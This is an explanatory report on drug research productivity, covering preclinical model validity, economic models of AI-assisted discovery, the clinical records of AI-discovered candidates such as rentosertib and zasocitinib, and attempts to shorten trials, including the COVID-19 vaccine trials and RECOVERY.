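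The hypothesis also risks being circular. Scannell and Bosley object to the claim that researchers have already picked the "low-hanging fruit" because its supporters often cite low output as evidence that the remaining problems are hard. Calling a disease model accurate because it led to drugs would be circular in the same way. A proper test would need estimates of ρ made before anyone knew which drugs would succeed.

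Scannell and Singh (2025) argue in *The predictive validity crisis* that the core problem of drug research is the collapse of predictive validity in preclinical models. This claim is stronger than the 2016 paper's, but it still seems to rest mainly on the model and historical cases.

### Attempts to measure predictive validity

Measuring ρ directly is difficult because companies try only the candidates that pass in patients, so nobody finds out how many of the rejected ones would have worked. Small differences in ρ also take a lot of data to detect. By the usual statistical formula, telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4 takes about 1,000 compounds per test if each test gets its own set. Only about 1,000 drug molecules are approved for use in patients, across all diseases.

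Scannell and colleagues describe several partial solutions:

- Researchers can run drugs with known effects through a test and compare the scores with what happened in patients. Some have done this for toxicity tests and cancer cell lines. It works only for diseases that already have a good number of drugs, and these are often the diseases that companies have left.
- Experts can score a model on a checklist. One of the co-authors developed a list for animal models with eight headings, including genetics, symptoms and the response to known drugs. For Alzheimer's disease, an expert would need several weeks to adapt the list and another week or two for each type of mouse or rat. The result is a structured opinion about ρ.
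- Companies can keep records of what they expected from each test and check them years later.

Many companies do much less than this. A review of documents for the first human trials of 28 compounds found that fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model.

By 2007, stroke researchers had found some evidence in animals for at least 883 drugs and had tried 97 of them in people. Only two clearly worked. One of the failures was tirilazad. The median delay between stroke and treatment was 10 minutes in animals and five hours in patients, a difference that a checklist might have caught. The animal results may have been right about treatment within 10 minutes, but almost no patient can be treated that quickly.

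Part of the problem is random error rather than bias. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories cannot reproduce 75 to 90% of preclinical results from high-profile journals. Larger samples can reduce random error, but repeating a biased test only makes the wrong result more precise.

Hepatitis C may be the best historical evidence that tests matter. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells. So little new virus appeared that they often could not tell it from the virus they had put in. A decade later, a German group created replicons, shortened versions of the viral genome that copy themselves reliably in cells. The first drugs that attack the virus directly all depended on replicons at some stage of their development. Replicons were useful even though they leave out part of the virus,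 so a test doesn't have to copy the disease completely. They also made large screens possible, so the case is evidence for the value of both accuracy and throughput.

Shih and two colleagues compared success rates across about 15,000 combinations of drug mechanism and disease. Some mechanisms, such as that of the main acid-blocking drugs for ulcers, always succeeded, and others always failed. Large differences in test accuracy could explain this pattern, but so could differences in how easy the diseases are to treat.

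Several of the 2022 paper's authors work for or own shares in companies that sell disease models or research services, so they stand to gain if drug companies spend more on better tests. They also explain why companies might spend too little. A company can patent a new molecule, but when it shows that a new kind of test works, competitors can often copy the test cheaply. Companies can avoid this problem by choosing diseases that already have good tests. Drug Target Review cites Vertex and Regeneron, which favour diseases with strong evidence from human genetics.

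### When better predictions lead to more discoveries

The economics paper *Superhuman science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) models a similar problem, with AI as the prediction tool. A developer has a vast number of possible designs, such as molecules, and the tool ranks them by their chance of success. A success is worth 1 and a test costs c, so the developer tests a design only if its chance of success is at least c. A better tool raises the chances at the top of the ranking and lowers them further down.

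If every success is valuable, a better tool normally makes more designs worth testing, and output rises. The gain is smaller when tests are expensive, because the developer can afford to test only the few most promising designs.

If the developer needs only one success, a better tool can reduce the number of tests. The follow-up model of Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, in which the developer tests one design at a time and stops at the first success, even allows output to fall while profit rises. Suppose there are ten designs and a test costs 0.08:

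| | Old tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for each design | 10% for all ten | 50% for one, 5.6% for the other nine |
| Designs worth testing | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of finding a success | 65% | 50% |
| Average number of tests | 6.5 | 1 |
| Expected profit | 0.13 | 0.42 |

The developer stops searching earlier because the remaining designs no longer look worth the cost. If other problems are waiting, the money saved can pay for five or six similar searches, so total output rises. Output falls only if the developer has nothing else worth searching for.

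Poor tests later in the process also reduce the benefit of a better tool. Agrawal and colleagues add a screen between prediction and the final test. The screen costs c₁, wrongly rejects a share x of the good designs and wrongly passes a share y of the bad ones. The final test costs c₂. If the developer drops every design that fails the screen, a design is worth starting only if its chance of success is at least:

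(c₁ + y·c₂) / ((1 − x)(1 − c₂) + y·c₂)

With c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.2, a design needs an initial chance of success of about 4% to be worth screening if the screen is wrong 10% of the time in both directions. If the screen is wrong 30% of the time, the design needs a chance of about 11%. A design with an 8% chance would then never be screened, even if the AI had estimated its chance correctly.

Ranking candidates more accurately helps even when the number that can be tested is fixed. If a clinic can test ten candidates a year and the share of good ones rises from 10% to 20%, it finds two drugs a year instead of one. Combinatorial chemistry mostly increased the number of candidates, while human genetics improved the ranking, which is consistent with their different records in drug discovery.

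The 2023 paper warns that the gains from AI may not arrive without large investments in testing capacity. Faster tests help most when a developer runs them one after another, because the developer can end the search after any result instead of paying for the next test.

*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models scientific productivity as the product of four factors: choosing questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Doubling any one factor therefore doubles the total, however weak the others are. This is far more optimistic than Amdahl's law, and it seems too optimistic for a field like drug development, where a better design still takes years to test.

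The 2022 model also assumes that the tool's estimates are right on average, so about half of the designs given a 50% chance of success do succeed. Scannell and Bosley worry about estimates that are wrong on average. If an AI system learns from laboratory tests that correlate weakly with results in patients, it may become very good at predicting the test results. A company that mistook those predictions for chances of success in patients would spend more on trials and find few additional drugs.

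## Drug candidates found with AI, 2020–2026

Since about 2020, companies have used AI to choose drug targets and design molecules. They report taking 12 to 18 months, instead of several years, to get from an idea to a compound ready for safety testing. Investors have put more than $18 billion into over 200 such companies, according to Fortune (2025). As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

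It is too early to conclude much from the lack of approvals. The first drug widely described as AI-designed entered Phase I in January 2020. Based on Sertkaya and colleagues' average times, a drug that started then and passed every stage would be approved around March 2027. Results from Phase II, where most drugs fail, are more informative.

### What "AI-discovered" can mean

AI can help choose the target, design the molecule or find a new use for an existing drug. The best-known candidates differ in which of these it did:

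| Candidate | Disease | Target or use | Molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Already known | Designed with AI |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Proposed with AI | Designed mainly by chemists |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Use found with AI | Old compound |
| REC-4881 | Hereditary bowel polyps | Use found with AI | Takeda's compound |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Proposed with AI | Designed with AI |
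| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Already known | Antibody engineered with AI |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Already known | Designed with physics simulation and some AI |

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and co-authors counted 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* explains that they searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies and included vaccines, repurposed drugs and ordinary molecules aimed at targets that AI had proposed. The count leaves out large drug companies that use similar software. It would be much lower if it included only drugs for which AI had supplied both the target and the molecule.

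The label has also broadened. Scannell observes that people now apply it to fields such as computational chemistry and biostatistics, which drug companies have used for decades.

One repurposed drug did reach patients quickly. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used its software to suggest baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The FDA authorised it for emergency use that November and fully approved it for hospitalised adults in 2022. Unlike most AI projects, this one could skip much of the usual process, because baricitinib had already gone through safety trials and was on the market. New trials could also recruit patients almost immediately because of the pandemic.

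### Which part of the work AI shortens

AI can shorten the repeated rounds of designing, making and testing in which chemists improve a molecule. Nathan Collins, co-founder of a company that sells automated chemistry, says in *The Evolving Role of AI in Shifting the Bottleneck* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2024) that a drug candidate has to meet 15 to 20 requirements at once and that the process generally takes three to five years. Chemists still do most of the making and testing by hand. Robots have handled liquids well for decades, but chemistry also involves gels, gases, corrosive substances and dangerous reactions.

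AI mainly speeds up the design step, but it may save more time by reducing the number of rounds chemists need. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of six weeks each, or 120 weeks in total, and design takes one week of each round. Instant design would cut the total to 100 weeks. If better predictions also let the chemists finish in eight rounds, the project would take 40 weeks.

The figures companies report fit this. Hong Kong-listed Insilico Medicine (2026) says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the discovery of Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib.

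| Project | Who reports it | Time to candidate | Molecules made |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Under 12 months | About 350 |
| Rentosertib | Ren and colleagues | About 18 months, including choice of target | – |
| Insilico's average | Insilico Medicine | 12–18 months | 60–200 |
| Conventional project | Insilico Medicine | 2.5–4 years | – |
| Conventional project | Steven Paul's group, 2010 | 4.5 years | – |

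The AI figures all come from companies that profit from the method. A company can also choose what counts as the start of a project, and it is more likely to publicise a fast project than a slow one. Still, Insilico has nominated 31 candidates, too many for one or two lucky projects to explain the average.

A drug takes 13.5 years from start to launch in the cost model from Paul's group. Cutting the first 4.5 years to 15 months would reduce the total to 10.25 years, making the process about 1.3 times as fast. Insilico's own figures for conventional projects give a speedup of 1.1 to 1.3 times.

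### Early candidates that companies dropped

DSP-1181, from Britain's Exscientia and Japan's Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, acted on a serotonin receptor that chemists had studied for decades. Sumitomo dropped it in 2022 because the Phase I results did not meet the company's criteria. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, the drug's safety profile was favourable, but such decisions often also depend on efficacy, competition and business strategy. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia also stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's results suggested that drugs of that type had little effect.

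BenevolentAI's eczema drug, BEN-2293, was a cream that blocks receptors involved in itching and inflammation. In April 2023 the company announced the results of a Phase IIa trial with 91 patients. The cream was safe, but it reduced neither itching nor inflammation more than a placebo did. BenevolentAI later laid off much of its staff.

REC-994 was the lead drug of the US company Recursion. Recursion's founders had tested about 2,100 known compounds on cells with a genetic fault that causes malformed blood vessels in the brain, and used software to find those that made the cells look healthy again. In a Phase II trial with 62 patients, the drug was safe, and early brain scans suggested it might shrink the malformations at the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. It shelved two others at the same time, in a round of cost-cutting after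 its merger with Exscientia.

BEN-2293 and REC-994 both failed in Phase II. Patients tolerated them but did not get better, as with most drugs that fail at this stage. For REC-994, the test on cells seems to have been a poor predictor of the drug's effect in patients.

### Rentosertib from target to Phase III

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually scar for unknown reasons. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

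Insilico's researchers began with molecular data from patients' tissue, such as which genes were unusually active. Their software combined these data with maps of how proteins interact and with text from scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. It then used several methods to rank the genes as possible drug targets. The researchers limited the search to kinases, a broad class of proteins, and filtered for those that a small molecule could block and that few people had studied for this disease. A kinase called TNIK ranked first. Other scientists had already linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had tried it as a target for this disease.

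To check the software, the researchers trained it on data from before a cutoff date and tested whether it could predict which targets drug companies took up afterwards. This test measures how well the software predicts companies' choices, but companies often choose targets that later fail. A better test would be whether it predicts which targets lead to drugs that help patients.

Other groups had published structures of TNIK, so a second AI system could generate molecules to fit a pocket in the protein. Compounds from the first rounds bound tightly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. More rounds of redesign led to rentosertib, which halves TNIK's activity at 31 nanomolar. At higher concentrations it also blocks several other kinases involved in scarring. If the drug works, part of the benefit may come from blocking those kinases, which would make its success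 weaker evidence that AI picked the right target.

After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a Phase IIa trial at 22 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew who received which. Patients could continue their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about equally common in all four groups, though *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that some patients had liver problems or diarrhoea.

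The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. Zuojun Xu and colleagues published these results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025:

| Group | Average change after 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 mL |
| Placebo | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

The difference of about 119 mL would be impressive if it held up, because patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of slightly below zero to about 240 mL for the true difference. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate an effect.

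Insilico Medicine skipped a larger Phase II trial of rentosertib in China, Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. On September 9, 2026, the company announced that it had dosed the first patient in Phase III. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

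Insilico Medicine plans to enroll the last patient in November 2028 and expects approval in September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). On this schedule, recruiting patients will take over two years, more than twice as long as treating each one. About 50 hospitals are taking part, so each needs to find only one patient every four months.

Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole process would take almost 11 years. If a conventional project would have needed 2.5 to 4 years to reach a candidate instead of 18 months, AI made the whole process 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

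Rentosertib will also face tougher competition than it would have in 2019. US regulators approved Jascayd, another drug for the disease, in 2025. Drug Discovery News reports that the two older drugs are about to lose patent protection, so cheaper versions will be hard to displace despite their side effects and limited benefits.

### Zasocitinib and other late-stage candidates

Zasocitinib is closer to approval. The FDA has given it a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda (2026) reports that in two Phase III trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks.

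Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. The US company Nimbus developed it with software from Schrödinger. The software mainly uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind, and uses machine learning to extend the calculations to more molecules. Takeda later bought the drug for $4 billion up front. AI did not choose the target, a protein called TYK2. Geneticists had already found that people with a less active version of it are less likely to get psoriasis, and Bristol Myers Squibb has sold a TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, since 2022.

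In Takeda's head-to-head trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on Sotyktu. Because both drugs act on the same target, this suggests that a better molecule can make a large difference to patients. It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to the software, because chemists developing a second drug for a target can learn from the first, and they often improved on it long before AI.

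GB-0895, an antibody from the US company Generate:Biomedicines, began Phase III in December 2025, nine months before rentosertib did. It targets a protein that an approved asthma drug already blocks. Recursion's REC-4881 is at an earlier stage. PharmaVoice reports that it reduced patients' polyps by a median of 43% over three months, and that most patients still had fewer polyps 12 weeks after stopping treatment.

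### Success rates by phase

Jayatunga and co-authors found that 21 of 24 drugs had succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II.

| | AI-discovered | 95% confidence interval | Industry average (Sertkaya and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 87.5% | 69–96% | 60.2% |
| Phase II | 40% | 17–69% | 35.9% |

The Phase I result is unlikely to be luck. If the true success rate were 60.2%, the chance of 21 or more successes in 24 would be about 0.4%. One explanation is that AI helps chemists avoid toxic or poorly absorbed molecules. Another, which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and others, is that most of the projects used familiar targets and types of molecule, which are less likely to cause unexpected problems.

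In Phase II, AI-discovered drugs could be doing anywhere from half as well as the average to almost twice as well. The sample is also mixed, with about half of the trials in cancer. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, still relies on these figures and interprets them as a sign that AI improves the molecule, which Phase I mainly tests, but not yet the choice of target, which Phase II tests.

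A higher Phase I success rate would be valuable even if the Phase II rate stayed the same. In the model from Paul's group, raising Phase I success from 54% to 87.5% cuts spending per approved drug by 18%, because fewer projects are needed for each approval. This assumes that the additional drugs that pass Phase I do as well in Phase II as the others. If AI only helps molecules with the wrong target pass Phase I, they will fail in Phase II instead, at greater cost.

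### Does AI help with the right problem?

Scannell argues that AI has made the most progress in areas that rarely limit drug research. Chemistry was already becoming easier, while companies still struggle to find out which targets matter in sick people. AI also needs good data, and for poorly treated diseases most of the data come from the same cell and animal models that have failed to identify good drugs. Scannell adds that computers have helped with drug chemistry and protein structures for decades, during which productivity fell enormously.

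Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano argued in 2021 that better decisions about which compounds to advance matter more than faster or cheaper work. They also pointed out that biological data are much harder to learn from than chemical data. Two atoms are either bonded or not, but a compound's toxicity depends on the dose, the patient and the length of treatment. A model trained on a database that simply labels compounds "toxic" or "safe" can therefore make wrong predictions.

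Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a blog for *Science*, has stressed that drugs mostly fail in human trials because they do not work or are unsafe. Few of the failed drugs would have succeeded if chemists had found them a year earlier. Lowe has made a similar point about AlphaFold, since a missing protein structure rarely holds up a project.

AI developers reply that they are working on this problem. Ren and colleagues write that choosing the wrong target early often leads to failure in Phase II years later, and that this risk makes large companies wary of new targets. Software that combines genetic, molecular and published evidence might find good targets that no single source would identify. Zhavoronkov says rentosertib shows that AI can reveal new biology as well as save time.

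They can also argue that a better molecule helps after Phase I too. A drug with the right target may still fail in Phase II if side effects keep the dose too low. A more selective molecule could allow a higher dose and succeed. Zasocitinib's advantage over Sotyktu fits this argument well.

Cheaper molecules could also improve knowledge of diseases. A trial in patients is the most reliable test of a target, but it needs a good molecule. If a company can find one among 100 compounds instead of thousands, it can afford to test targets that used to look too risky. Even failed trials would supply human data for future models. Insilico plans to measure proteins in its Phase III patients partly to learn which other diseases the drug might treat.

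The results so far fit the critics' view better, because AI-discovered drugs have done unusually well in Phase I and about as well as other drugs in Phase II. Cheaper molecules would also leave most of the cost of testing a risky target, since Paul's group put a Phase II project at $40 million and optimising a lead at $10 million. But the developers are right that molecules and targets are hard to separate, and the drugs in the 2024 count came from much weaker AI systems than today's.

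### What would show that AI picks better drugs

Higher success in Phase II would be the most direct evidence, but detecting it requires far more drugs. If the ordinary success rate is 36% and AI raises it to 50%, researchers would need results for about 95 AI-discovered drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a doubling to 72% would take only about 14 drugs. At that rate, the chance of four or fewer successes in the first ten would have been only about 3%, so an improvement that large already looks unlikely for the early systems.

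Researchers should also compare AI-discovered drugs with conventional drugs that treat the same disease and have similar prior evidence for their targets. If drugs for proven targets passed Phase II 55% of the time and drugs for new targets 25%, a company that worked only on proven targets would beat the industry average without being any better at choosing drugs.

Companies could also record their software's predictions before each Phase II trial and later check whether the predictions were right on average. The software should do better than simple rules, such as choosing targets with genetic support. Testing it on old trials is faster but less reliable, because its training data may include their outcomes.

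Rentosertib's Phase III result will get a lot of attention but will be limited evidence about AI in general. Suppose AI-discovered drugs pass Phase III 85% of the time if AI improves the choice of drugs, and 65% of the time if it does not. A success would multiply the odds that AI helps by only 1.3, while a failure would cut them by more than half.

Results for the latest AI systems will take much longer. MedCity News reports that Isomorphic Labs, which builds on AlphaFold, has postponed its first human trials to the end of 2026. Based on the average times from Sertkaya and colleagues, a candidate that entered nonclinical testing in December 2026 would finish Phase II around March 2033, unless companies shorten the tests and trials.

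## Attempts to shorten drug testing and clinical trials, 2020–2026

Safety tests, clinical trials and regulatory review take up most of the time between finding a promising molecule and approving a drug. In 2020 companies completed these stages far faster than usual for COVID-19 vaccines. The fastest vaccine took eight months of clinical development. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, which uses European registration data, gives a median of 7.3 years for the infectious-disease drugs and vaccines it covers.

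Some of the reasons for that speed, such as quick approvals and hospitals ready to recruit, could help with other drugs, but others, such as the huge number of infections, could not. Governments and companies have since tried many ways to shorten testing, but few have measured how much time these methods save.

### Where the time goes

Sertkaya and colleagues' averages add up to 7.2 years from the start of Phase I to approval. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 10.5 years for 2011–2020, with 2.3 for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, 3.3 for Phase III and 1.3 for the regulatory process.

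The table below breaks this time into steps. The times come from different kinds of trial, so they don't add up to the length of one typical trial. The first three are US figures from *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan by the Department of Health and Human Services to win early trials back from countries such as China. The time to the first patient is an average from a French centre for trials in children, reported in *Analysis of Paediatric Clinical Trial Characteristics and Activity Over 23 Years*. The times for recruitment, follow-up and analysis come from the schedule of a 44-patient cancer trial in Lebanon and Jordan, *Short-course radiation followed by mFOLFOX-6 plus avelumab for locally-advanced rectal adenocarcinoma*.

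| Step | Example | What mainly sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application for a first human trial | 380 days after asking the FDA for a meeting | Organisation, and biology in the animal tests |
| FDA check before the trial | 30 days | Organisation |
| Ethics approval and hospital contracts | Up to 13 months | Organisation |
| Opening a site to first patient | 4.3 months | Organisation, and how rare the patients are |
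| Recruitment | 18 months | Both |
| Treatment and follow-up | 3 years | Biology |
| Analysis and report | 7 months | Organisation |
| Regulatory review | About 16 months | Organisation |

The cancer trial would take 61 months from first patient to final report. If its organisers could recruit everyone on the first day and report the results on the last, it would still take 36 months, because cancer can take years to return. Removing the recruitment and reporting delays would make the trial 1.7 times as fast.

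Trial set-up has more room for improvement. At one cancer centre, the median time from an ethics committee's discussion to its approval was 56 days, according to *Establishing a Clinical Trial Quality Team in a Comprehensive Cancer Center*. In US trials without federal funding, dozens of hospitals may each review the same plan, and each negotiates its own contract. HHS reports that trials in Australia can begin less than 70 days after the company submits its final plan.

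### How effect size and event rate set the length

Suppose a company tests a drug to prevent heart attacks, with half of the patients on a placebo. The trial can end once enough patients have had a heart attack to tell the two groups apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed is roughly:

heart attacks needed = 31.4 / (ln r)²

Here r is the heart attack rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that prevents 20% of heart attacks has an r of 0.8, so the trial needs 631 heart attacks. If 5% of patients on the placebo and 4% of those on the drug have a heart attack each year, reaching 631 takes about 14,000 patient-years, or two years with 7,000 patients.

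| Heart attacks prevented | Number needed | Wait if 5% a year have one on placebo | Wait if 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 631 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 66 | 3 months | 15 months |

These waits assume that all 7,000 patients start on the same day. If they join evenly over two years, the trial in the first row takes three years instead of two. The company can shorten the wait by enrolling more patients, but it then has to find them. A larger drug effect would shorten the wait much more.

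### The COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) finished designing their vaccine two days later.

| Moderna's vaccine | Date in 2020 | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Design finished | January 13 | 2 |
| First volunteer in Phase I | March 16 | 65 |
| First volunteer in Phase II | May 29 | 139 |
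| First volunteer in Phase III | July 27 | 198 |
| First efficacy result | November 16 | 310 |
| FDA emergency authorisation | December 18 | 342 |

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, less than 1% of the time it took to reach authorisation. If design had taken two months, authorisation would have come after about 400 days, which would still have been extremely fast. The two-day design also depended on years of earlier work. Researchers studying the related MERS virus had already found how to hold the spike protein in the right shape, and Moderna had tested other mRNA vaccines in people.

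Several things made the later stages fast:

- **Overlapping phases.** Moderna started Phase III two months after Phase II, without waiting for it to finish. BioNTech and Pfizer combined the phases in one trial.
- **Advance purchases.** In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of BioNTech and Pfizer's vaccine if it won authorisation. It also paid for much of Moderna's development. Companies could make doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.
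- **Trial networks.** NIH combined networks of clinics that it had built for research on HIV and other infections. Moderna enrolled 30,000 people in under three months.
- **Quick review.** The FDA authorised BioNTech and Pfizer's vaccine three weeks after they applied. This was for emergency use, and full approval followed in August 2021.

The infection rate was just as important. BioNTech and Pfizer's main analysis included 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. People on the placebo fell ill at a rate of about 7% a year, so the trial collected these cases after following each participant for an average of six to seven weeks. At a tenth of that rate, collecting them would have taken well over a year. The vaccine's large effect also made the result clear with few cases.

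Some COVID-19 vaccines that were developed quickly still failed. Merck dropped both of its candidates in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses, and CureVac's mRNA vaccine was only 48% effective.

### The RECOVERY trial

RECOVERY, a British trial run by the University of Oxford, tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after the researchers drafted the plan. By early June it had over 11,500 patients in about 175 hospitals.

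The researchers kept the work for hospital staff to a minimum. A doctor entered a few details online, and a computer randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs. Staff filled in one short follow-up form, and the researchers got other information from National Health Service records. They could drop or add a drug without setting up another trial.

On June 16, 2020, the investigators running the RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid from the 1950s, saved lives among patients hospitalized with Covid-19. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those who got it died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those who did not. Among patients who needed no extra oxygen, the drug did not help and may have done harm. The investigators also found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not reduce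 deaths.

Many other COVID-19 trials also had plenty of potential patients, but were too small or poorly designed to give an answer. FDA officials later looked at 2,895 treatment groups in trials worldwide and judged only about 5% to be randomised and large enough. RECOVERY's organisation therefore seems to have made a difference. RECOVERY also had advantages that most trials lack, since its drugs already existed and it needed only 28 days to see whether a patient survived.

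### Which of these conditions can other trials repeat?

Hospitals can keep trial networks ready and use simple forms for any common disease. Regulators can review data as they arrive if they have enough staff. But a trial for a slow disease can't produce results in six weeks, and few diseases would justify the same public spending.

Companies can overlap phases for most drugs, but doing so is expensive because most drugs fail in Phase II. In the cost model from Steven Paul's group, a company puts 4.6 drugs into Phase II and 1.6 into Phase III for each approval. Starting Phase III for all 4.6 without waiting for Phase II results would add about $450 million to the $873 million spent per approved drug and save at most two and a half years. The extra cost would be lower if the company stopped each Phase III trial as soon as the drug failed Phase II.

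Small companies already combine the early phases. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* has data from nine companies, and eight of the drugs either skipped Phase I or merged it with Phase II. The median time from first trial to approval was still 7.9 years.

### Finding the right patients

Fewer than 5% of cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, although over 70% are willing to, according to research that HHS cites. AI can help find eligible patients by comparing medical records with a trial's entry rules. Researchers at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham tested this with about 4,500 potential participants in a heart-failure study. They randomly assigned each person to screening by staff alone or by staff with a language model. The study enrolled 35 people from the AI group and 19 from the staff-only group.

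This is good evidence that AI can speed up recruitment, though it comes from a single hospital group. The effect on a whole project is smaller. Rentosertib's Phase III needs over two years of recruitment, so doubling the speed of recruitment would save about one year of a project lasting almost 11.

Choosing patients who are more likely to benefit may save more time. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compares other cancer drugs with those developed for selected patients, such as people with a particular mutation. The drugs for selected patients spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for the others. The FDA's approval phase took about six months for both groups. Part of the gap could come from differences in the diseases treated or from companies selecting patients for their most promising drugs.

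Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn in the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that personalised treatments could slow trials by splitting patients into ever smaller groups. However, a trial needs fewer patients if the drug works much better in the selected group. If a drug halved the rate of heart attacks in a fifth of patients and did nothing for the rest, a trial of all patients would show a reduction of only 10% and need about 34 times as many patients as a trial of that fifth alone. Suitable patients would arrive a fifth as often, so the selective trial would finish recruiting about seven times as fast. If the drug worked equally well in everyone, selecting a fifth of patients would make recruitment take five times as long.

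### Adaptive trials and surrogate endpoints

In an adaptive trial, researchers follow rules set in advance to change the trial as results come in, for example by dropping a treatment that isn't working. Bayesian statistics can help by combining new data with earlier evidence. If a trial needs 200 patients in each of two groups, and old trials supply as much information as 100 placebo patients would, the company has to recruit 300 people instead of 400. The result will be misleading if the earlier patients were healthier or sicker than the new ones.

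The US breast cancer trial I-SPY 2 uses both methods. Its investigators judged a combination of two drugs, veliparib and carboplatin, promising after only 72 patients had received it. A later Phase III trial with 634 patients confirmed that the combination worked better than standard chemotherapy, but carboplatin without veliparib did just as well. I-SPY 2 had quickly identified an effective combination, but it had not tested whether veliparib contributed to the effect.

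Another way to shorten trials is to measure a surrogate endpoint, which changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. For example, a cancer trial can measure tumour shrinkage in place of survival. The FDA has granted accelerated approval on this kind of evidence since 1992, and companies are supposed to confirm the benefit afterwards.

Estimates of the time saved by accelerated approval differ a lot. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval complete clinical development about three years sooner. For cancer drugs, *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* finds a difference of 6.4 months, which could be due to chance. Neither figure shows how long the same drugs would have taken without accelerated approval.

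A surrogate can also fail to predict whether a drug helps patients. Researchers followed 46 cancer drug uses that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 43% of these uses. Some of the others may still help patients, but their early approval saved time partly by leaving open whether they do.

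### US regulatory changes in 2025 and 2026

The reforms in Operation TrialBlazer mostly concern the period before the first human trial. Companies often collect more data than the FDA needs at that point, such as proof that a drug remains stable for much longer than the trial lasts. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that limiting the data to what Phase I needs would save 6 to 12 months. That would shorten the path from nonclinical testing to approval from 117 months to between 105 and 111, making it 1.05 to 1.11 times as fast.

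The FDA formally launched a pilot programme in September 2026 (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The programme pairs companies with research institutions to prepare their applications. The FDA is also considering a rule that a single ethics committee should review each multi-hospital trial. New draft guidance explains when one good trial with supporting evidence is enough for approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that most of the package consists of proposals, non-binding drafts and voluntary pilots.

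Even if the planned reforms go to plan, starting a US trial would take about 15 months, seven months longer than in China, according to BioCentury's *Planned reforms could narrow, but not close, U.S.-China trial start gap* (2026). That is less than half the current worst case, so the slowest projects could save over 15 months.

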